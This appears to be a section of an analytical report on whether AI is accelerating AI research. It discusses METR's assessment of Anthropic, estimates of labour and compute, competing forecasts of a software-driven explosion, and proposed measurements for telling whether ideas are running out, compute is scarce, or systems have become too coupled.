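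The tasks' limited coverage is a more serious concern. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures, but those three are mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to study is the part of research where foresight matters most, so this result is directly relevant to whether AI can take over the whole process.

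AI also looks less capable on work inside companies than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's trend. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that the task length in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October 2026. If that continues, the benchmark overstates the pace of progress as well as the level, whereas a constant gap of 33 times would only mean that real work is about five doublings, or 18 months, behind the benchmark.

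### The pace at Anthropic

METR staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main public evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index for Anthropic's models has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies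 tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Data on unreleased models make it much harder to argue that AI ability jumped once and then went back to improving at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could make that argument.

METR guesses that AI's own contribution to the research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Its analysis is the closest thing to a direct search, inside a leading company, for anything that slows progress. But outsiders cannot check the finding about diminishing returns, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks along with most of the evidence METR found most informative.

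### How much research the faster pace takes

Progress could double in speed while each hour of research achieved less than before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra labour the faster pace requires. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic study. The calculation has three steps:

1. Overall progress comes from training compute and from better software. If each used to contribute half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
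2. Software research itself needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments stays on its old trend, progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour must then be four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the boost has to keep growing. Cotra thinks it may now be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report that AI multiplies their labour about twelvefold. If that is right, twelve times as much labour brings only two to three times as much software progress, by Cotra's estimate, so each unit of labour achieves between a sixth and a quarter of what it used to. Most of this fall would come from having too little compute for so much labour. If progress grows with the square root of labour when compute is limited, twelve times the labour would bring about 3.5 times the progress.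 Scarcer ideas or more coupled systems could explain the rest of the fall, or the staff may overestimate how much AI helps them.

Other evidence on the boost is indirect. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with this inference.

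Extra compute for experiments could also explain part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but experiments use a separate share of a company's machines. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. To make software progress 2.5 times as fast, a company needs 5.3 times as much labour if compute for experiments stays on its old trend, but only 2.5 times as much if labour and compute rise together. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become faster would have a strong incentive to give them more compute, and that allowing for this puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. This argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, and figures on how the company divided its compute would be better evidence. METR had planned to check how much went to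 capabilities and how much to safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the study.

### Whether the acceleration will continue

A tool that doubles researchers' output gives one step up in speed. For progress to keep accelerating, r has to be above 1.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the evidence supports this. In a November 2026 discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that better software alone, with compute and data held fixed, would cause an explosion within three years. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In the same discussion, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of an explosion above 50% and thought AI research would more likely than not be fully automated in 2027.

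Their disagreement is partly about how long a feedback loop would last. In 2025, Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software-driven explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, or a little over three doublings. Davidson and Houlden expect at least several orders of magnitude. Past trends cannot settle this, because both sides are predicting what will happen once AI does all the research and compute no longer grows alongside it.

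Recent forecasts have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Their earlier underestimate is evidence against a strong brake so far, but it doesn't show that r is above 1.

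### Three causes of a slowdown

Research could become less productive for at least three reasons. Good ideas may be running out. Researchers may have more ideas than compute to test them. Or the systems may have become so coupled that ideas which work alone fail in combination. Estimates of r don't separate these causes, because they compare only total research effort with total improvement.

Each cause should leave a different pattern in a laboratory's records:

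| Measurement | Ideas running out | Scarce compute | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from a typical new idea in a small, simple recipe | Falls | Steady | Steady |
| Share of that gain that remains in the full recipe | Steady | Steady | Falls |
| Effect of more compute for experiments | Small | Large | Moderate |
| Further changes that each adopted change makes necessary | Steady | Steady | Rise |

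Scarce compute is the easiest limit to test. With Tadepalli's exponents, doubling the compute for experiments should make software progress about 37% faster. If a laboratory opens a large new data centre and its progress barely changes, compute was probably not the main limit.

Developers could separate the other two causes by testing each improvement they adopted in 2023 and in 2026 in both a simple recipe from 2022 and the current one. If the 2026 improvements help less than the 2023 ones even in the simple recipe, good ideas are becoming scarcer. If they help as much in the simple recipe but lose most of their benefit in the current one, the recipe itself has become harder to improve.

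Two ideas may also overlap by fixing the same weakness, in which case the second adds little but does no harm. This may be why ASI-Arch's improvements helped least in networks that people had already optimised heavily, though those networks may also have had less room to improve. Coupling is the better explanation if the second idea damages some other ability, or works only after developers readjust several settings. The experiment therefore has to measure side effects as well as average performance.

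An AI company could also use its change records to calculate how many further requests each change request for its training code leads to on average. In the sensor system that Giffin and colleagues studied, the figure was about 0.13. If the company's figure rose steadily from one model to the next, that would be direct evidence of a cost of complexity, even if extra compute and AI labour kept overall progress fast.
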